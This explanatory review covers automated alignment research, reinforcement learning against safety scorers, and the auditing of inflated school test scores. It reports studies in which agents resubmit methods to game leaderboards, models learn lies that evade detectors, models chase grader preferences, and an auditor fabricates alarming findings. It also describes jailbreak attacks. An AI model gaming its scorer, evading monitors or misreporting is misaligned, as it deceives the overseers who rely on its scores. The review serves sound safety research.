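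The agents never saw the test questions or learned which additional benchmark the researchers had held out. For all ten problems, the method with the best working score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose one of the leading methods for each problem, and tested it in two further ways. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods, so the Petri results are stronger evidence of real improvement than the held-out scores.

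For two of the problems, Chen and colleagues also checked whether a better working score meant a better audit result. They ranked the methods that had improved the working score without failing the capability checks and audited four of them. A lower Petri score indicates safer behavior.

| Problem | Untrained model | Bottom-ranked method | Method near the 10th percentile | Method near the middle | Top-ranked method |
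|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods made the models much safer, but little or no safer than the middle-ranked ones did. Part of the lead of the best of roughly 150 methods is probably due to luck, and some may be score inflation. Chen and colleagues also suggest that small models may be unable to improve much further, or that progress continues too slowly to detect with four methods. The bottom-ranked method for deception raised the working score slightly but made the model more deceptive in the audit.

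The choice of benchmarks strongly affected whether methods generalised. When a team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks of the same problem, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The researchers repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each team optimised a different benchmark and made substantial progress on it, but the winning methods brought almost no average change on benchmarks the teams had not seen. The agents could find methods that generalised, but they did so reliably only when the score covered several versions of the problem.

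The safer models scored lower on following instructions with all ten selected methods, and for five of those methods the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. General knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten, and school mathematics scores for seven. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed any of these three abilities, but they counted harm as clear only when the error margins of the old and new scores no longer overlapped, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points.

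In two larger experiments, agents spent a week training models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters on ten safety problems at once. They optimised the Petri score, so it no longer provided independent evidence. The researchers added checks for unnecessary refusals, incoherent text and signs that the model recognised the test. Each version's overall score combined how many problems improved with how much of the gap each improvement closed. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 but failed the refusal check. The best version that passed every check reached 21.6. Without the refusal check, the loop would have selected the version that scored 48.0, which would have more than doubled the reported gain.

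Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a Petri alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This suggests that the approach can work on a frontier model, but the agents had again optimised the score that the researchers reported.

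Some agents tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a final result.

The experiments covered problems that benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks, where both people and AI systems may miss serious mistakes. Good results on measurable problems therefore don't show that automated research would be reliable on the rest.

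### The loop behind Safin-1.5

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop used for *Safin-1.5* and applies it to four models. In each round, automated attackers look for prompts that make the current model respond unsafely. The loop then trains several candidate versions on the successful attacks and keeps the one with the largest safety gain among those that pass its usefulness checks. Each model went through one to three accepted rounds.

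The training attacks started from requests in the WildJailbreak dataset. Zheng and colleagues tested the finished models on separate WildJailbreak prompts and on X-Teaming, in which several AI agents adapt an attack during a conversation. The loop had not trained on X-Teaming attacks. The table gives percentages before and after the loop.

| Model | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Successful X-Teaming attacks | Harmless requests answered |
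|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.1 → 0.5 | 80.5 → 17.0 | 96.0 → 98.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.2 → 2.6 | 100.0 → 27.7 | 96.0 → 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.2 → 0.7 | 98.7 → 37.7 | 96.4 → 98.4 |
| Safin-1 | 2.1 → 0.4 | 64.8 → 43.4 | 88.4 → 85.6 |

There is good evidence that the loop produced real improvement. It eliminated 83% to 98% of the successful WildJailbreak attacks and 33% to 79% of the successful X-Teaming attacks. The WildJailbreak results alone would have overstated the protection against new attacks, but that protection still improved greatly. Qwen and DeepSeek also answered more harmless requests than before, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain their gains.

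All four models became slightly worse at following instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Ministral also lost 5.1 points on a test of difficult science questions and 3.3 points on a broad knowledge test.

The results for *Safin-1.5* itself are harder to interpret. The success rate of H-CoT attacks, which insert false reasoning to mislead the model, fell from 82% in Safin-1 to 14% in Safin-1.5. The loop did not train on these attacks, but the developers used H-CoT results when choosing training recipes and model versions, so H-CoT is not a clean held-out test.

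X-Teaming was not among the tests used for those choices, and its success rate fell from 64.8% to 32.1%. However, Safin-1.5 also includes an architectural change that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of the model. The published comparison has no X-Teaming result for the model after that change but before the loop, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the loop.

The choice of starting point also affects how much the rate of answering harmless requests appears to fall. Safin-1 answered 88.4% of these requests and Safin-1.5 answered 86.8%, a drop of 1.6 points. But the architectural change and further training had raised the rate to 95.2% before the loop began, so the loop lowered it by 8.4 points. The loop's acceptance rule limits how far the rate can fall below the starting model's, so either the limit was generous or the validation cases missed part of the decline.

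## Training a model on a safety scorer

Zheng and colleagues' loop used a safety score to choose which of several trained versions of a model to keep. In reinforcement learning, the scores determine how the weights change, often over hundreds of small updates.

### One update

In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness in each.
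2. The scorer rates every answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and those with below-average scores become less likely.

Suppose four answers to a question about medicines score 2, 2, 2 and 6. The average is 3, so three answers count as −1 and the last as +3. The update makes answers like the last one more likely, whether it scored 6 because its advice was better or because it contained a warning phrase that the scorer overrates.

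Many developers also penalise drift from the starting model. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective as

average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty also limits how far the score can rise. Kaplan (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence.

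The objective has an exact solution, which depends heavily on β. The best possible model multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a shortcut appears in one answer in 1,000 and scores one point more than any other answer. The best possible model uses the shortcut 0.7% of the time with β = 0.5 and 96% of the time with β = 0.1. Choosing the best of 16 drafts would select the shortcut only about 1.6% of the time, because the drafts still come from the original model. Real training usually stops before reaching the exact solution, but it moves toward it.

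### How a rare habit becomes common

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation. A trait is any measurable feature of an answer, such as agreeing with the user. Let *s* be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the answer's probability. Then

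change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and *s*.

If a share *p* of answers has the trait, the covariance equals

*p*(1 − *p*)(ω₁ − ω₀),

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. Growth is therefore slow while the trait is rare and speeds up as it spreads. If every update multiplies the odds of a trait by 1.5, a trait found in 1% of answers reaches 37% after 10 updates and 97% after 20. A trait that never appears can't spread in this way.

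Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect the score. Soubki and colleagues built a toy system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where the reward depended only on an answer's quality. A trait that tended to occur in good answers became more common, and one that tended to occur in bad answers became rarer. A model that usually apologises when it refuses dangerous requests could start apologising more often under a scorer that gives no credit for apologies.

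They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, sometimes a wrong one. The reward depended only on correctness. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. However, each estimate used the model from both before and after the update, so the match shows that the equation accounts for changes correctly, but not that anyone could have forecast them.

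*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found a similar pattern in how models reason. During reinforcement learning, the success rate of each type of reasoning stayed fairly stable, and performance changed mainly because some types became more common.

Chance can affect which habit training reinforces. In Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), a toy project, a small model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained on those ratings. All 60 runs started from the same model but produced models that behaved very differently. One began saying that its answer deserved full marks.

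### Accuracy that collapsed while the reward rose

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics without using the correct answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model evaluated its own work, so the evaluator also changed during training. They had the correct answers, so they could track accuracy separately.

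Training with the imperfect scorer raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as a comparison run that rewarded right answers directly. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, asserting without support that the answer was right or repeating it many times.

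When the reward was the average rating from four different models, it rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two of the fixed-weight evaluators, so the problem can occur even when the evaluator doesn't change during training.

Showing the evaluator a small share of the right answers prevented the collapse. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers showed it the right answer before asking for its verdict on 10% of the training prompts. When they did this for only 1% of the prompts, accuracy declined slightly.

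The logarithm may explain why so few known answers were enough. If the evaluator's confidence in a wrong solution rises from 90% to 99%, the reward increases by about 0.1. If the right answer cuts that confidence from 90% to 0.01%, the reward falls by about 9.1. One exposed error can therefore cancel nearly 100 small gains from misleading the evaluator. A scorer that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't penalize an exposed error so much more heavily than it rewards a small gain, so it might need a larger share of known answers.

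Known answers are also harder to supply for safety. A new solution to a mathematics problem can be checked against the one right answer, but people may have to judge each new answer to a medical question. The approach fits best when facts settle the question, such as whether it is safe to run a microwave with metal inside. The exact shares may differ for other models and problems, because the collapse experiments used one small model and one set of problems. The researchers' update formula also has no drift penalty, which may have made the collapse easier.

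A model can learn the wrong behavior even when its final answers are scored with perfect accuracy. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the right answer in each training prompt and a random answer in each test prompt. Models trained on correctness tended to argue for whatever answer the prompt contained. A model trained instead on whether its solution followed logically from the question solved over 80% of the test problems despite the misleading answers. Sound reasoning was an implicit part of the goal, but scoring only the final answer did not measure it.

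Human raters can have the same weakness as evaluator models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

Changing how the scorer judges can help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a scorer rated each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to mislead. Training also had to include harmless models to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and did well on a separate set of harder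 cases.

### Training with a lie detector

A lie detector is an appealing safety scorer because it can flag deception that people miss. A model trained on the detector's scores might become honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests which of these happens.

The researchers created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the facts provided.

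Cundy and Gleave simulated a company with two groups of raters. Cheap raters don't notice lies and tend to prefer them, while expensive raters recognise them. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train a detector that reads a language model's internal signals as it processes an answer. The detector sends suspicious answers to the expensive raters. An honest answer scores 1 point, a lie that the detector catches scores −1, and a lie that it misses scores 2. These scores determine which answer the simulated raters prefer, and the model then trains on their preferences.

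The highest reward therefore goes to a model that lies without triggering the detector. Ordinary lies would rarely pay. If the detector catches a share *t* of them, they earn an average of

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*,

which beats the 1 point for honesty only if *t* is below one third.

Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains only on pairs of existing answers. In GRPO, the model writes new answers during training and can discover which kinds score well. The table gives results from 100 prompts for three of the trained models.

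| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies. At a detection rate of 57%, ordinary lies would earn only 0.29 points on average, so a general preference for lying can't explain the result. The model had moved towards lies that the detector tended to miss, and the researchers confirmed that its answers nearly always escaped the detector used in training.

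With DPO, deception increased gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the lack of exploration, because a model that sees one fixed pair of answers per question gets little information about which lies escape detection. But earlier comparisons found that methods in which the model writes its own answers generally perform better, so switching to DPO may reduce quality somewhat.

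The drift penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. At a detection rate of about 68%, GRPO with a weak penalty (β below 0.05) produced about 90% undetected lies, and strengthening the penalty reduced deception towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. The starting models had already been trained to be honest, and a drift penalty helps preserve that honesty. It would probably help less if the starting model often lied.

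A developer can raise the detection rate by accepting more false alarms. In these experiments, the detector caught 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged one honest answer in 1,000, and 91% when it wrongly flagged one in 100. For 10,000 honest answers, the second setting means about 100 unnecessary reviews instead of 10. The extra reviews seem worthwhile to avoid a model that lies most of the time.

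The detector's verdicts alone would have made the most deceptive models look honest. Cundy and Gleave discovered the deception because they had GPT-4o separately compare each answer with the facts, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. The detector still scored many of the undetected lies as more suspicious than honest answers, so a stricter threshold after training could have caught them, but with more false alarms. Among other precautions, the researchers recommend a separate monitor that is not used in training.

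The study used models with up to 8 billion parameters and one set of examples, so the 70% threshold may not apply elsewhere. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may also need fewer missed lies to learn what escapes detection. In one comparison, a reward model that reproduced the intended rewards more accurately generally led to more deception at the same detection rate, presumably because it also better reproduced the extra reward for undetected lies.

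Training against monitors that read a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk, since it can remove the warning signs without removing the misbehaviour.

### Aiming at the grader

A model could also learn a strategy that works with many scorers: consider what the grader rewards, then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions, so developers can't use a safety score to tell them apart.

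To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work. A model was reward-seeking to the extent that the documents about the grader changed its choice. The researchers used training documents instead of describing the grader in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and give the answer it expected the testers to want.

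They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run aimed at improving its abilities. The table shows how often two of these versions broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had read about the grader. In 14 coding tests about harmless preferences, such as which type of quotation mark to use, later versions also increasingly followed the grader over users or developers. The results changed little during training when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

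Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flawed tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to exploit tests.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these rates don't describe the model that OpenAI released. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

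If a model seeks reward, safety training may not remove that tendency. It could teach the model which behaviour earns points in a certain kind of test without changing what the model does elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who trained models against covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing. The training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A fall in covert actions on familiar tests could therefore overstate the improvement elsewhere, as could the results of an audit that the model recognises.

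### Predicting which habits will spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a local trick works in only one environment and starts out 1,000 times as common there as a general strategy that works everywhere. Both earn the same reward, and each update that rewards a strategy makes it 1.1 times as likely relative to the alternatives. After 100 updates in that environment, the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick benefits from only 10 of them, while the general strategy benefits from all 100. The general strategy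 then gains on the trick by a factor of 1.1⁹⁰, or about 5,300, and ends up about five times as common. With only two environments, the trick would still be ahead by about 8.5 to 1.

In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. This result depends on rewards for reward-seeking in one environment making it more likely in the others.

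The same calculation applies to good general strategies, such as working out what the user needs and doing it honestly, so variety alone favours neither these strategies nor reward-seeking. Which spreads faster also depends on how common each is at the start and how often the scorer's errors favour reward-seeking.

Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model with equal computation on, say, 2, 10 and 50 kinds of environment, then applying Højmark and colleagues' method to each copy. If reward-seeking doesn't increase with the variety of environments over several runs, the prediction fails for that set-up. Researchers could also measure helpfulness and honesty on tasks without an obvious grader to see whether good general habits had spread as well.

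A developer could run a smaller test on a safety scorer. Before training, the developer would collect many of the model's answers and measure how strongly features such as apologies, warnings and length correlate with higher scores among answers to the same prompt. The developer would then record a forecast of which features will increase and compare it with new answers from the trained model. Unlike the checks by Soubki and colleagues, this test bases its forecast only on information from before the update, so the forecast can be wrong. A successful forecast would also identify useless features in time to change the scorer.

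### Evidence that safety training carries over

Reinforcement learning can also improve behaviour well beyond the cases used in training. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that reinforcement learning with a partly rule-based scorer significantly improved safety without extensive human data. More recent experiments test directly whether such gains appear in new situations.

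In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations. The conversations covered 12 fields and 15 traits, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the study, *OpenAI新论文* (2026). In one conversation, a user writing an article about treating Crohn's disease with curcumin can't find a clinical study that the model had mentioned. A good answer withdraws the claim instead of inventing another reference.

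These conversations made up only 5% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement-learning data. A control model was trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone. The model with the extra conversations did better than the control on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and other beneficial behaviour. Even when the extra conversations covered only health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking in other fields, which a shortcut that worked only on health questions could not explain. The gains also persisted under adversarial pressure. However, many of the 53 evaluations probably measure overlapping qualities, so they provide fewer than 53 independent results, and the count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

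In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data. The trained model improved in fields left out of training and on general safety benchmarks, and it better resisted prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. Results on other models were much weaker. The researchers suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

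Rentschler and Roberts also found a benefit beyond the training data. They trained one version of a model on reading questions, with a reward for matching the right answer. A second version got an additional reward when it judged that the text supported its own answer. They then tested both on FaithEval, which measures whether a model follows a supplied text even when the text contradicts common knowledge. The untrained model scored 28.2%, the first version 61.8% and the second 70.4%. The difference between the two trained versions is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but with only 300 questions, its true size is uncertain. But on new questions from the training sources, the extra reward lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%. About two thirds of that drop came from a single source, where accuracy was 50.7% without the extra reward and 24.2% with it.

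None of these results rules out reward-seeking, because a model that has learned what graders like could also score higher on many benchmarks in different fields. Researchers could test for this by applying Højmark and colleagues' method before and after training on beneficial traits. If the training made honesty itself more stable, documents claiming that the grader rewards dishonesty should influence the trained model less than they influence the original.

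## How researchers audited rising school test scores

Testing a trained model in new situations is a kind of audit, and education researchers have run similar audits on schools since about 1990. They compare scores on the operational test, which schools are under pressure to raise, with scores on a low-stakes audit test of the same subject. If scores rise much more on the operational test, part of the rise is probably inflation. But the gap could also arise because the audit test is harder, covers different material or matters less to pupils. One early study used three audit tests in the same district, which makes it possible to check several of these explanations.

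### Three audit tests in one district

Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied third-graders in a large, poor urban U.S. district in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991). They promised not to identify the district or its tests, because officials feared political trouble. Another district withdrew because of the same fear weeks before the testing.

Until 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. From 1987 it used Test B, a similar test from a different series, and published each school's median score. Scores were in grade equivalents, so a score of 3.7 is the national median for the seventh month of third grade, and a difference of 0.1 is one academic month.

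In 1990, the researchers chose classrooms at random and gave different groups of schools one of three tests:

- A parallel form of Test B, with new questions built to the same design.
- An alternate form, which matched the content of Test B and the district's curriculum but used other formats. It included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer.
- Test C, which the district had dropped four years earlier.

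The pupils had also taken Test B that spring. The table shows how scores on each audit test differed from the same pupils' scores on Test B, in academic months and national percentile points.

| Audit test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form | 1 month lower, same percentile | 1 month and 2 points lower | 1 month and 2 points higher |
| Alternate form | 7 months and 15 points lower | 3 months and 7 points lower | – |
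| Test C | 7 months and 16 points lower | same month, 4 points lower | 2 months and 13 points lower |

In mathematics, the median pupil in the Test C group scored at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B but at the 51st on Test C. These pupils were about average on Test C, another ordinary mathematics test, but the district's own results alone would have suggested that they were well ahead of the country.

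The parallel form helps to explain the gap. Koretz and colleagues list three reasons its scores could differ from those on the district's test. Pupils might not try hard on a test without consequences, or teachers might have drilled the exact questions in the district's version. Either would lower scores on the parallel form. Practice would raise them, because pupils took the parallel form a few weeks after the district's test. The researchers couldn't measure these influences separately, but scores on the two tests were almost the same.

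Low motivation is therefore an unlikely cause of the seven-month gap in mathematics. If pupils had lost seven months through lack of effort, practice would have had to add about six months to scores on the parallel form to hide the loss. This evidence is limited because only about 135 pupils took the parallel form, and they scored higher than the district as a whole. Pupils might also try less on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, but the gap in mathematics was just as large on Test C, which was multiple-choice.

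The same result shows that a parallel form can miss score inflation. The pupils' skills carried over to new questions in Test B's style but much less to other tests of the same subject. If the researchers had used only the new questions, they would have concluded that the district's scores were sound.

The alternate form raises a different problem, because open-ended questions are usually harder. Koretz and colleagues equated the two tests in two other districts, neither of which used Test B under pressure. They matched scores on the alternate form to scores on Test B among pupils there, then applied that conversion in the district they were studying. After the conversion, the format would not have produced a gap if it was equally hard for everyone. The conversion could still mislead if the other districts taught a different curriculum.

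The researchers also used Test C to compare scores over time. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced Test B, partly because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and stronger national sample. By 1990, the median on Test B had risen to 4.3, an apparent recovery. But when the researchers gave Test C again that year, the median was 3.83, about four months below the 1986 level.

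Preparation for Test C had probably inflated the 1986 score, so this fall doesn't prove that pupils knew less mathematics in 1990. It suggests that schools had become better at one test while losing their advantage on the other. Changes in the pupil population can't explain the overall fall, since the typical school's minority enrolment changed by less than two percentage points.

The reading results are less consistent. Scores on Test C also fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, but the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B. One reason may be that reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated.

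Averages also hid large differences between schools. In mathematics, 5 of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Test B's scale stretches high scores, which exaggerates the most extreme cases. Still, an audit of the whole district would be little help in judging how far to trust any one school's score.

### Later audits in Texas, Kentucky and Chicago

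Later researchers often used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils take and that has no consequences for their schools. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more material than a test that every pupil takes in full.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared Texas scores on NAEP and the state test. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and its results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the gains nationwide. For white pupils, the NAEP gain was about 40% of the gain on the state test.

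The two tests also differed on the gap between white and black pupils, which shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half as large as on NAEP. Some pupils may have reached the top of the state test's scale, which would have narrowed the gap artificially. But that would also have held down the state test's gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

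In a separate study, Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The correlation between the state mathematics test and one of these, also a mathematics test, was 0.46 among individual pupils but only 0.02 among school averages. School averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. For example, the correlation between the researchers' mathematics test and a science test rose from 0.55 among pupils to 0.78 among schools.

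One explanation is that schools differed in how intensively they prepared for the state test. Preparation could raise a whole school's average without changing which pupils were strongest, so it would distort comparisons between schools more than between pupils. However, with only 20 schools, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.45, and the schools were not a representative sample.

Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* notes that Kentucky also made much larger gains on its state test than on NAEP. According to the Hoover Institution, the state's average on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly. The ACT is a weaker audit than NAEP because many pupils take it by choice, and the group who take it can change from year to year.

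Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used unusually detailed records from Chicago. Starting in 1996–97, pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score on the ITBS test to move up a grade. Schools where too few pupils met national reading norms went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Chicago's ITBS scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading, relative to scores in other Midwestern cities.

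Chicago pupils also took a state test, the IGAP, which had no comparable consequences. Their IGAP scores were already rising before the policy and kept rising afterwards, with no general acceleration when it began. The policy seems to have produced a sharp additional rise in ITBS scores but little or none in IGAP scores. Comparing only the total gains over the decade makes the ITBS gains look sound, because scores on the two tests rose by similar amounts.

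Jacob then compared answers to individual ITBS questions across years in which pupils had taken the identical version. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which the ITBS emphasised, and by 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and problem-solving, which suggests reallocation. In reading, all types of question improved about equally, but correct answers rose by 6.7 points in the last fifth of the test and by only 3.6 points in the first fifth, which suggests that pupils kept concentrating for longer.

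More pupils also answered every question, which raises scores because wrong answers carried no penalty. But even if all the extra answers were random guesses, guessing would explain only 10% to 15% of the gains. The rise in total scores came from a mix of better computation, greater stamina, some guessing and perhaps other improvements. An audit test could show that much of the rise didn't carry over, but only the item analysis indicated what had changed.

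### Audit items inside the operational test

Separate audit tests have practical weaknesses. NAEP covers only a few grades and isn't given every year. Schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and the scores are usually on different scales. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which place audit items inside the operational test. Pupils answer all the questions in one sitting, which removes most of the difference in motivation.

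There are two kinds of audit item. A content audit item tests an important part of the target that the operational questions leave out. If a test never covers probability, for example, a few probability questions can reveal whether schools have stopped teaching it. A style audit item tests the usual content without the usual incidental features. It might use a right-angled triangle whose sides don't fit the ratios in the preparation book.

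Audit items can also be harder for reasons unrelated to inflation. Koretz and Béguin cite research on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, in which close copies of a question were generally easier than questions that tested the same mathematics in a different style. A gap measured at one time is therefore ambiguous. A gap that grows over time, or is larger where schools have prepared more intensively, is better evidence of inflation.

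#### How linking items can hide inflation

Ordinary tests already repeat some questions, called linking items, from year to year so that developers can put different years' tests on one scale. If pupils do better on the linking items, developers conclude that pupils have improved. If they do better only on the new questions, developers conclude that those questions were easier.

This reasoning fails if preparation makes the linking items easier. Suppose pupils originally answer 60% of the linking items correctly and would have answered 50% of the audit items correctly. Three years of coaching raise their result on the linking items to 70%, while their knowledge of mathematics stays the same. The scoring procedure counts the extra 10 points as learning and raises everybody's scores.

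If the developers introduce the audit items only in the third year, they will find a 20-point gap (70% versus 50%). Half of the gap exists because the audit items are harder and half because of coaching, but nobody measured the original gap, so the developers can't separate the two. If they then use the linking items to estimate how hard the audit items are, they will attribute all 20 points to difficulty, and the results will show no inflation.

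#### Starting early or adding items later

Including audit items from the first year solves this problem. In the example, the developers would see the gap grow from 10 to 20 points and know that 10 points of improvement hadn't carried over. But they would have to write the items before knowing which patterns the test will repeat or which ones teachers will exploit. Teachers would also see the items from the start and could prepare for them. Rotating several sets of items, or giving them to only a sample of pupils at first, would reduce that risk.

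Developers who add audit items later can first study old tests and preparation books, then write items that address the shortcuts teachers use. But they miss the first years, when inflation often grows fastest. They can still compare schools. If the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items is 24 points in schools with rapid gains and 16 points in the rest, the 8-point difference suggests more inflation in the first group, provided the gaps would otherwise have been similar. This comparison can detect uneven inflation but not inflation that affects all schools equally.

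Developers can also combine the two approaches, or give both kinds of item to pupils in a place that doesn't use the operational test. Testing pupils elsewhere follows the same logic as the equating in the 1991 study. It requires cooperation from schools that gain little from it, and pupils there might skip difficult open-ended questions because the test doesn't count. This would make the audit items seem harder than they are, so the audit would underestimate inflation.

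#### What happened in practice

Koretz and Béguin describe an early attempt by Koretz and Barron (1998), who compared new questions with ones that Kentucky had repeated from previous years. If schools had prepared for the old questions, the new ones should have been relatively harder in the schools with the largest gains. Koretz and Barron found a modest effect of this kind in three of four comparisons in mathematics, but none in reading. The new questions still resembled the old ones, so preparation probably helped with both. The parallel form in the 1991 study had the same weakness.

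*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials with purpose-built audit items, in New York mathematics tests for three grades. Earlier research had already documented inflation there, so the trials tested whether the items could detect it. The gap between ordinary and audit items was often related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, including school poverty and whether a pupil had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before. Teachers have the most reason to coach pupils just below that mark, who are known as "bubble kids".

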